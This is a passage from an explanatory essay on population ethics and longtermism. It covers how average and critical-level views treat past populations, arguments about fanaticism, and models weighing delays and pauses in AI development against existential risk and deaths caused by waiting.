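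The past can also matter if value has an upper bound. If value always rises with total welfare, the past doesn't change the ranking of outcomes that are certain, but it can change which risks are worth taking. Suppose a world with total welfare T has a value of T/(T + 100), which never reaches 1. We can choose between 100 more units for certain and a 50 percent chance of 300. With no past, the expected value is 0.5 for the certain gain and 0.375 for the gamble. If the past contained 1,000 units, the expected value is 0.917 for the certain gain and 0.919 for the gamble, so the gamble is slightly better.

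### The Egypt objection

McMahan objected to the average view because he thought it implausible that whether to have a child now should depend on how many people lived in the Stone Age and how well off they were. Parfit later made the objection famous using the example of ancient Egypt, arguing that research in Egyptology can't be relevant to whether we should have children. If animals count, the average view also makes research on prehistoric fish relevant.

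Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, point out that some views that violate separability are less implausible than others. Someone might think it matters whether a child would be much worse off than others in the same community. On that view, other people's welfare is relevant, but only if the child would have some relationship with them.

One attempt to avoid the objection is to average welfare within each generation and add up the averages. The welfare of ancient Egyptians then doesn't affect whether we should have children, but it would still have affected whether their contemporaries in Mesoamerica should, even though neither group knew the other existed. If the averages include animals, it might be better to delay having a happy child until after a year when huge numbers of cicadas hatch.

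Adding up the average welfare of each period can also rank an outcome as better when it is worse for everyone. Tarsney and colleagues imagine two people born in one period with welfare 21 and 31, and a third born in the next with welfare 11. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If everyone's welfare falls by 1 and the person who had 21 is born in the later period instead, the averages become 30 and 15, which add up to 45.

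*Egyptology and Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2023) applies the Egypt objection to choices under risk. In the example with the upper bound, whether to gamble on the future depends on how much welfare there was in the past. Past welfare seems as irrelevant to this choice as it did to having children. Wilkinson uses this kind of argument to support fanaticism, the view that any finite amount of value is worth giving up for a tiny chance of some greater amount.

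The alternatives to fanaticism are also unattractive, though many people would prefer them. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that a theory that isn't this reckless must either allow people to pass up arbitrarily large gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or deny that "better than" is transitive (that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C). Putting an upper bound on value therefore avoids fanaticism but leads to other implausible results.

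### When the past is very large

Tarsney and Thomas allow for the influence of the past. They show that if enough beings are unaffected by a choice, the average view ranks the options in nearly the same way as a separable view. These beings, which they call the background population, include everyone in the past and any present or future beings whose numbers and welfare would be the same whatever we chose.

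Suppose the background contains N lives with average welfare *c*, and an option adds *n* lives with average welfare *w*. The average then changes by

*n*(*w* − *c*) ÷ (*n* + N)

If *N* is always far larger than *n*, the denominator barely changes between options, so the ranking depends only on *n*(*w* − *c*). A critical-level view ranks options this way. New lives are a gain if their welfare is above *c*, the background average, and the gain is proportional to their number.

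In the earlier example, which had no background population, raising ten billion people from welfare 1 to 2 was always better on the average view than creating new people with welfare 1.5. After including 10¹³ past animals with an average welfare of 0, creating new people is better on the average view if they number more than about 6.7 billion, which is almost exactly the threshold on the total view.

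Variable value views also approach a critical-level view, and many egalitarian views approach a prioritarian one. An exception is a view that ranks everyone from worst off to best off and gives each successive person, say, 10 percent less weight. If at least 86 people already have welfare 100, this view implies that adding two people at 99 is better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000, because the person at 1,000 comes so late in the ranking that their welfare gets very little weight.

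If most of the background consists of small wild animals, its average lifetime welfare is probably close to zero, because most of them live so briefly. Suppose an animal lives for one year, and that year is as bad as a typical human year is good. Its lifetime welfare is −0.01, on a scale where a good human life of a century is +1. With a critical level of −0.01, each good human life counts as +1.01, almost the same as the +1 it counts for on the total view.

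The difference still matters for slightly bad lives. A life at −0.005 is above the critical level, so adding it counts as a gain of 0.005. Just over 202 million such lives would be a better addition than a million good ones. The average may also be far from zero if we count an animal as a small fraction of a being because its life is short or its brain is small. The critical level then depends on how bad the animals' experience was per unit, and could be much lower than −0.01.

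### Human survival on the average view

Tarsney and Thomas illustrate their result with a choice between helping the present generation and preventing a catastrophe. The present generation has 10¹⁰ people with average welfare 1. If there is no catastrophe, another 10¹⁷ people will live, roughly ten billion per century for a billion years, with average welfare 2. The background population has average welfare 0.

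The table's middle column compares securing this future with raising the present generation's welfare from 1 to 1.5. The last column uses the trade-off from the paper's published version, where the chance of catastrophe starts at 50 percent.

| View and background | Value of securing the future, relative to raising the present from 1 to 1.5 | Welfare per present person worth giving up to reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points |
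|---|---|---|
| Average view, no background | 2 times | 0.0002 |
| Average view, 10¹³ lives | 4,000 times | 0.4 |
| Average view, 10²⁰ lives | 40 million times | 2,000 |
| Critical-level view | 40 million times | 2,000 |

With no background of past lives, securing the future raises the average from 1 to nearly 2, and a future a thousand times larger would raise it hardly any further. With 10¹³ past lives at zero, helping ten billion people barely changes the average, while securing the future can still raise it to nearly 2. The background of 10¹³ is a low estimate that includes only mammals, with a heavy discount, and even a background of 10²⁰ is smaller than the estimate for all vertebrates.

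The average view can demand huge sacrifices even without a background. Suppose the present generation would have average welfare 1.5 if the catastrophe happened. Preventing it would then be worth a loss of up to five million units of welfare for each person in the present generation, because that generation would be only one ten-millionth of all people, so its misery would have little effect on the average.

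On the average view, past animals can also determine whether humanity's survival is good at all. Suppose future people would have welfare 0.5, half that of people today. Without past animals, adding these future people would lower the average from 1 to about 0.5. But if there have been 5 × 10²⁰ past animals with welfare zero, enough future people could raise the average from almost 0 to almost 0.5. The poor lives of past animals are therefore a reason to want humanity to survive.

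### A future much larger than the past

A successful Singularity could make the future far larger than 10¹⁷ lives. Newberry's cautious estimate of 10³⁰ is two billion times the 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates in the past, so the past population is no longer large compared with the population affected by choices about the whole future. With the other numbers unchanged, securing 10³⁰ lives would be worth about 2 × 10¹¹ times as much as raising the present generation's welfare from 1 to 1.5. On the critical-level view, it would be worth 4 × 10²⁰ times as much.

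The average view still gives the future enormous importance, but because of the size of the past. Increasing the number of future lives from 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ would make almost no difference. On this view, a future of 10²⁷ lives with welfare of 2.1 each is also better than one of 10³⁰ lives with welfare of 2 each, although the larger future has about 950 times as much total welfare.

Including nematodes could change this, since more than 10³⁰ of them may have lived. If 10³⁰ had lived, with an average welfare of 0, a future of 10³⁰ lives with an average welfare of 2 would raise the overall average to 1, and a future ten times larger would raise it to about 1.8. The size of the future would matter again, but much less than on the total view.

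The background could be larger still if there are other inhabited worlds. Tarsney and Thomas note that the whole universe appears to be at least 100 times as large as the part we could ever reach, so if life arises in many places, at least 99 percent of it should be beyond our reach. If many other civilisations expand as much as ours could, the background would be much larger than any future we could create, and the average view would behave like a critical-level view even for choices about the whole future.

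But those civilisations could have very high or very low average welfare. If their average were 2 and future people from Earth had welfare 1, a larger human future would make the world worse, even if everyone in it were happy.

It also isn't enough for such civilisations to be likely. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance of 10³² lives elsewhere with average welfare 0, and a 1 percent chance of none. If we maximise the expected average, securing 10³⁰ lives is worth about 4 × 10¹¹ times as much as helping the present generation, compared with 4 × 10²⁰ times if the other civilisations were certain to exist. Helping present people changes the average so much more if we are alone that even a 1 percent chance of being alone accounts for nearly all the expected benefit of helping them. We are so unsure whether anyone else exists that the average view probably remains far from the total view on this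 question.

### Counting only the causal future

Someone who accepts the average view could ignore the past by counting only beings in their causal future, the part of the universe that their actions could still affect. Bostrom discussed such a rule in work on infinite worlds. The rule fits the intuition that Stone Age people are irrelevant to choices today, and it removes all past animals from the average. Unless other beings also counted, a huge future would then be good only if its people were happier on average than people today.

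One of Tarsney and Thomas's three replies is that the rule abandons an appealing reason for doing good, namely that doing good makes the world as a whole better. It is harder to explain why we should improve average welfare in our own causal future if doing so makes the world as a whole worse.

They also show that two people who follow the rule can work against each other. Ann must create either one person with welfare 0, who will die before Ben chooses, or one person with welfare −1, who will live afterwards. Ben then creates either three people with welfare 5 or one person with welfare 6.

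If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben ignores them because they are in the past, and he creates the one person at 6. The average for Ann is then 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben has to include them. Three people at 5 give him an average of 3.5, and one person at 6 gives only 2.5, so he creates the three. Ann therefore creates the person at −1, because she gets 3.5 instead of 3. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5 to this outcome, since the average would have been 3.75 for Ann and 5 for Ben.

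Ann and Ben could avoid this by making a binding agreement, but people in different centuries usually can't. This seems a more serious objection than the first reply, which may not persuade someone who already thinks the distant past is irrelevant.

The remaining reply is that our causal future may also contain a large background. Most choices will hardly change the number of wild animals over the next century or how well they live, even if they change which particular animals are born. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate this background at 10¹² mammals, or 10¹⁴ vertebrates. Most people alive today are also background for a choice such as whether to spend $1 million on malaria nets or on reducing existential risk.

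This works better for small choices than for choices about the Singularity, which could completely change how many wild animals there are and how they live. But even if all 10¹⁴ vertebrates remained in the background, with average welfare 0, securing a vast future with average welfare 2 would be worth about 40,000 times as much as raising the present generation's welfare from 1 to 1.5.

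## How do the estimates change what people prioritise?

On the total view, past welfare never affects which option is best. The size of the future also makes no difference to many choices, but it completely determines the best option in others.

### When the size of the future cancels

Suppose a good long-term future would contain V lives. A project on AI safety raises the chance of that future by 2 in a billion, and a project on preventing pandemics raises it by 1 in a billion. They are worth

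AI safety: 2 × 10⁻⁹ × V

pandemic prevention: 1 × 10⁻⁹ × V

The safety project is twice as good whether V is 10¹⁴ or 10⁵⁴. So someone choosing between the two projects needs to know which works better, and can ignore how many people a star could support.

The choice between the pandemic project and a health programme that saves a million people today depends on V. If humanity stays on Earth and V is 10¹⁴, the pandemic project adds 100,000 expected future lives, fewer than the health programme saves. If V is 10³⁰, the project adds 10²¹ expected lives, and a million is negligible by comparison. The two are equal when V is 10¹⁵. The estimates therefore strongly affect how much to spend on the long-term future, but have much less effect on how to spend it.

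This cancelling works only if both projects protect the same future. A bunker might save a population that would never leave Earth, while safer AI might also make it possible to settle other star systems. Comparing these projects requires a view on how much larger the second future would be.

### Safety against speed

Bostrom worked out how many potential lives each second of delay in settling space would lose, which looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. He drew the opposite conclusion. Suppose a successful civilisation would produce the same welfare every year for T years, and has a chance *p* of succeeding. A delay of *d* years then loses *p* × *d* years' worth of welfare, and raising the chance of success by Δ gains Δ × T years' worth. These are equal when

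*d* = (Δ ÷ *p*) × T

If the future would last a billion years and success is already likely, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 0.01 × 1 billion = 10 million years. Bostrom says "over 10 million" because galaxies last for billions of years. The number of people per star doesn't affect the result, because doubling it would double both the loss from delay and the gain from safety.

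The trade-off depends on how long civilisation would last. If it lasted only a thousand years, a percentage point would be worth ten years of delay.

Delay also lets galaxies drift out of reach. On Ord's figures, about three of the 20 billion reachable galaxies are lost each year. That is 0.15 billionths of the total, less than the billionth lost per year in the example above. For a future lasting trillions of years, the lost galaxies would be the larger loss, but reducing risk by one percentage point would still justify a delay of tens of millions of years.

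### Waiting between generations of AI

A current proposal to slow AI development shows how lopsided this comparison is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued that AI companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined laws that would, among other things, limit how fast AI systems can improve their successors. He recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. It has also put off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

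Ninety days is about a quarter of a billionth of a billion-year future. On the total view, a single 90-day wait is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than about 2.5 in 10 billion. For a 60-day wait, the threshold is about 1.6 in 10 billion.

Repeated waits would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by less than their combined length. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of how AI research might speed up. A 60-day wait after each new AI model delayed superintelligence by a total of 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are this short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The threshold is about 3.4 in 10 billion for the 126-day delay and 1 in 10 billion for the 37-day delay.

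Gould and Bostock meant this as a criticism. Amodei had hoped pacing might add "an extra year or two", but the proposed waits would add only a few months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the 14-day wait is like slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the driver needs to stop. Amodei argues that a full stop would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

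On the total view, the time lost to a pause is too small to affect this argument. A ten-year pause would use up only a hundred-millionth of a billion-year future. But a pause would be a terrible mistake if it gave the lead to less careful developers and increased the risk overall.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models one way a pause could go wrong. A lab faces some risk of catastrophe each month, even while it pauses, and safety research gradually lowers that risk. Suppose the risk is 0.1 percent a month, research lowers it by a tenth a month (continuously compounded), and the lab pauses for three months. The pause adds

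0.1% × (1 − e^(−0.1 × 3)) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 0.26%

If the lab would otherwise face a total risk of 5 percent after resuming, the research cuts it to about 3.7 percent. The pause reduces the risk by about one percentage point overall, which is about 40 million times the reduction needed to justify a 90-day wait on the total view. If the research achieves nothing, the pause only exposes the lab to three more months of danger.

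### People who would die waiting

Waiting looks much worse on a person-affecting view, which gives priority to people who exist now or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction is bad because it harms those people, not because it prevents future lives. Someone who dies the year before a cure for ageing loses a great deal, and more people die with every year of delay.

Bostrom (2026) models this trade-off in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, so if a 90-day wait postponed life-saving cures by 90 days, about 15 million people would die in the meantime. He compares launching superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

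People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. An immediate launch with a risk *x* of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33 percent.

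The choice is less stark if people can wait for safety research. Let *p* be the risk of launching now and *r* the yearly rate at which research reduces it. Let *m₀* and *m₁* be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. Rearranging Bostrom's solution, the best time to launch is when

*p* × *r* = (1 − *p*) × *m₀* − *m₁*

The left side is how much another year of research would lower the risk. The right side is the chance of dying during that year, multiplied by the chance that a launch would have worked, minus a small correction for people who would still die after a launch.

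The same reasoning applies to humanity as a whole if one replaces each person's risk of death with the risk that something other than AI destroys civilisation first. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) takes this approach. The table assumes an initial AI risk of 20 percent. For the total view, it also assumes a 0.1 percent yearly risk from other causes, which a successful launch would end.

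| Yearly fall in AI risk | People alive now: launch when risk reaches | Wait | Total view: launch when risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 9% | 79 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 0.14% | 7 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 0.04% | 2.7 years |

Under the total view, the best wait is longer in every row, but not millions of years, because waiting exposes civilisation to other dangers. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that it would be rational for selfish people to accept an even higher risk.

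Bostrom's model seems to overstate the harm of short waits. Its death rate of 1 in 40 means that 2.5 percent of people die in the first year, whereas the actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.76 percent of the world's population per year. The actual rate is lower because many of the people in the 40-year average are young and won't die soon. If the AI risk is 10 percent, a 90-day wait has to lower it by about 0.54 percentage points to be worthwhile in Bostrom's model, but only by about 0.15 at the actual death rate. Even the lower figure is about six million times the threshold on the total view.

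In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety research can go faster once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the technology quickly and pause for a few months or years before fully deploying it. Amodei's pauses come earlier, between generations of AI, but they also give researchers time with a new system before it speeds up development. These pauses apply only to research on improving AI, so doctors and biologists could keep using existing AI models.

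Bostrom thinks giving priority to people who are old, ill or poor favours an earlier launch, because they have less to lose from a risky launch and less time to wait. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as moving development into secret or military projects, but says the models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, finds the case for speed in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent". Bostrom writes in the preface that he had planned to analyse the impersonal view too but left it out for length. The omission matters a lot, since including future generations can lengthen the wait from eight months to 29 years.

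Economists who count only present people don't all accept such high risks either. Jones (2025) considers AI that would raise economic growth to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone at the start. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, a 33 percent risk is acceptable. If extra income adds less welfare than that, the acceptable risk falls to 2 percent or less, because rich people gain more from staying alive than from consuming more. It rises to about 25 percent if AI would also halve death rates.

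### Pausing science

Whether to speed up science in general can also depend on the value of the future. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) compares a world where science continues as usual with one where it pauses for a year. The pause makes people poorer and less healthy than they would have been, but also delays a "time of perils" in which more people could engineer dangerous viruses.

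If these viruses could kill many people but never end civilisation, continuing science is clearly better unless the new dangers kill more than about 0.13 to 0.15 percent of people a year. Clancy takes his risk estimates from a forecasting tournament. Forecasts by superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) imply that the dangers would kill 0.002 percent of people a year, while those by experts in the field imply 0.04 percent.

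Extinction changes the answer. Clancy measures the value of what comes after the present era in years of the whole world's current welfare. A year of extra danger brings a small chance of losing all of it, so roughly

value at which a pause breaks even ≈ benefit of a year of science ÷ yearly extinction risk

| Forecasters | Yearly extinction risk | Pause science if the future is worth more than |
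|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.00016% | 19,000 to 90,000 years of current welfare |
| Experts | 0.023% | 100 to 500 years |

The ranges come from different assumptions about how science affects health and population. Multiplying each threshold by its risk implies that a year of science is worth between about a week and two months of the world's current welfare.

Someone who expects civilisation to last a few more centuries at its current size might want to pause on the experts' figures but not on the superforecasters'. A million years with 11 billion people at today's average welfare would be worth about 1.4 million years, enough to favour a pause on either. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the galaxy could be decisive. If the galaxy held a billion times today's population for a billion years, that chance would be worth

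10⁻¹² × 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 1 million years of current welfare

Discounting the future can reverse this. With 1 percent annual income growth, a future like the present is worth 19,000 years if it is discounted by about 0.05 percent a year, but only 95 years if it is discounted by about 1.4 percent. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' estimates. His model doesn't include extinction caused by AI, so it can't show whether to pause AI research.

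### Survival or quality

Forethought's *Better Futures* might change how people who already agree that the long-term future matters most divide their effort. It uses guesses of about 80 percent for survival and 10 percent for the quality of a surviving future. With these figures, raising survival by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 10 percent = 0.1 points of expected value, while raising quality by one point adds 0.01 × 80 percent = 0.8 points, eight times as much.

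The size of the best future cancels out of this comparison too, so the choice depends on how far a given amount of effort can move each number. Equal proportional gains are equally valuable, so going from 80 to 84 percent survival adds as much as going from 10 to 10.5 percent quality. Quality has much more room to improve, but if the same money could raise survival by nine percentage points or quality by one, survival would still be the better investment.

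This could move money from preventing extinction towards decisions such as how to treat digital minds or share resources in space. That spending would be a poor investment if later generations undid the decisions. If the average future in which humanity survives were bad, improving those futures would be urgent, and raising the odds of survival would do harm.

### Influence that fades

The effects of people's actions may not last long enough for the size of the distant future to matter. Christian Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023) compares two ways to spend a million dollars. Health care in poor countries would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. Reducing existential risk would raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, a deliberately cautious guess.

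In every later year, there is some chance *r* of an event that makes the earlier effort irrelevant. A civilisation that survived one catastrophe might die in another, or a new civilisation might replace one that had died out. The expected effect therefore shrinks exponentially, and adding it up over all future years means dividing the first year's effect by *r*. If civilisation stays on Earth and produces six billion good years of life annually, the total is

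2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ ÷ *r*

This equals 10,000 when *r* is 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, so reducing existential risk is better than health care only if such events happen less often than about once every 80 million years.

The condition is far easier to meet if civilisation spreads through space. If it expands at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, and the break-even rate rises to about 1 in 7,400 a year. But Ord's estimate of a 17 percent existential risk over the coming century is equivalent to about 1 in 540 a year. If that rate continued for ever, Tarsney's million dollars would do more good in health care.

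Uncertainty about *r* strengthens the case for the long term. In the spreading model, the total effect is roughly proportional to 1/*r*⁴, so it is 10,000 times larger if *r* is ten times smaller. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that *r* is 1 in 1,000, which would make health care thousands of times better than reducing existential risk. They see a 1 percent chance that *r* is 1 in 100,000, which would make reducing existential risk about 33,000 times better. On average, reducing existential risk is then about 330 times better, even though they think it is almost certainly the worse choice. Tarsney concludes that the case for the long term is strong for people willing to act on very small chances, and otherwise depends on debatable facts about the future.

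### Risk that lasts

In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is high should see less value in reducing it now. If humanity survives this century but faces the same risk in each later one, it probably won't last long anyway.

Suppose each century is worth *v* and has a risk *R* of ending everything. If humanity survives this century, it can expect 1/*R* centuries of value, counting this one. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *f* × *R*, so the gain is

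*f* × *R* × *v* ÷ *R* = *f* × *v*

If every century carries the same risk, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent. Removing all of it is worth only one century. Reducing risk is worth somewhat more if value grows over time. With a 20 percent risk in every century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half as much as the present century if value grows in proportion to time, and 4.5 times as much as the present century if it grows with the square of time.

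One reply is that the danger may be temporary. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the risk stays at 20 percent for some number of centuries and then falls permanently.

| How long the 20% risk lasts | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.01% per century |
|---|---|---|
| This century only | 2 centuries | 200 centuries |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 centuries | 160 centuries |
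| 20 centuries | 0.13 centuries | 3 centuries |
| 50 centuries | 0.10 centuries | 0.10 centuries |

The danger has to end soon, and the risk after that has to be very low. Clancy notes that forecasters expect the yearly chance of a major engineered pandemic to fall later this century. But the experts' estimate falls only from 0.41 to 0.13 percent, and the superforecasters' from 0.06 to 0.05 percent, which are much smaller drops than the one in the last column. A successful Singularity might lower the risk more. Bostrom suggests that well-behaved superintelligence could help prevent wars and defend against new weapons.

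A Singularity could also weaken Thorstad's argument without making anyone safer. His formula limits how many centuries civilisation can expect to last, but each century could become much more valuable. Suppose the risk stays at 20 percent a century, but from next century people fill the Solar System and produce two billion times as much welfare. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 160 million times the welfare of the present century. The argument is therefore weaker against futures that are valuable because they contain many people than against those that are valuable because they last a long time.

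The case for working on AI risk also depends on there being some risk to remove. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many people who prioritise the long term regard AI as this century's largest existential risk. Poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes if the arguments for that risk are weak.

### Tiny chances of vast value

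Many people reject the idea that a one-in-a-trillion chance should decide anything, however much is at stake. Beckstead and Thomas show that this idea is hard to avoid. In their example, you have a ticket that gives you one more year of happy life. You are offered a swap for a ticket that gives ten years with 99.9 percent probability, then another for 100 years at 99.9 percent of the previous probability, and so on. Each swap looks reasonable, but after 50,000 of them you will almost certainly die now, with less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

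Avoiding this conclusion requires refusing one of the swaps or giving up transitivity, and Wilkinson would rather accept the gamble. Someone who finds accepting it absurd could reasonably treat the paradox as unsolved and avoid relying on the most extreme estimates.

But one person's chance of making a difference can be tiny even when the combined effect of many people is much larger. Suppose a million people can together reduce existential risk by one percentage point. Each person's share is 1 in 100 million. If they all ignore chances below one in a million, nobody contributes, and the risk stays one percentage point higher than it could have been. It makes more sense to judge the effort as a whole, as people often do with voting.

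That reply doesn't help with Clancy's one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the galaxy. Cooperation doesn't make that chance any larger, because the large future itself may be impossible. Someone who ignores such remote futures could still support the million-person effort if a more likely future was large enough.

### The case without astronomical numbers

Governments may not need estimates of the distant future's value to justify preventing catastrophes. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on prevention. They think a democracy should not base policy on the argument from the distant future, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by present people for minuscule reductions in risk.

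The ordinary calculation uses what policymakers pay to save a life. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that this is around $10 million in the United States. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. If the risk is spread over twenty years, it could justify spending about 5 percent of output every year, provided the spending works. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. In most of the scenarios Jones models, spending at least 1 percent of output a year on AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no value.

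Suppose a $400 billion programme reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 340 million Americans by 0.1 percentage points. It saves 340,000 lives in expectation. At $10 million per life, these are worth $3.4 trillion, more than eight times the programme's cost. If 10³⁰ future lives were at stake and each was valued at the same amount, almost any spending would be acceptable, even if it ruined everyone alive today.

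The ordinary case depends much more on how much the spending reduces risk. The programme in the example reduces risk by 2.5 in a billion for each million dollars. If a million dollars reduced risk by only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, Tarsney's figure, it would provide about $68 worth of protection to Americans, and could be worth spending only if the future were very large.
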